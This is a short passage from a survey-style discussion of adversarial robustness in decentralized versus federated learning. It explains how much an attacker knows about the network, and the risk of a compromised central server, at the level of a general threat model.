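The comparison also depends on what the attacker knows. Gabrielli and Tolomei list Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso, who address the question in *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?*, among the researchers who assume that the attacker knows the whole network. An attacker without that knowledge could not pick the best positions. With a server, the attacker has no position to pick among the clients, but an attacker who takes over the server controls the model that every client receives.
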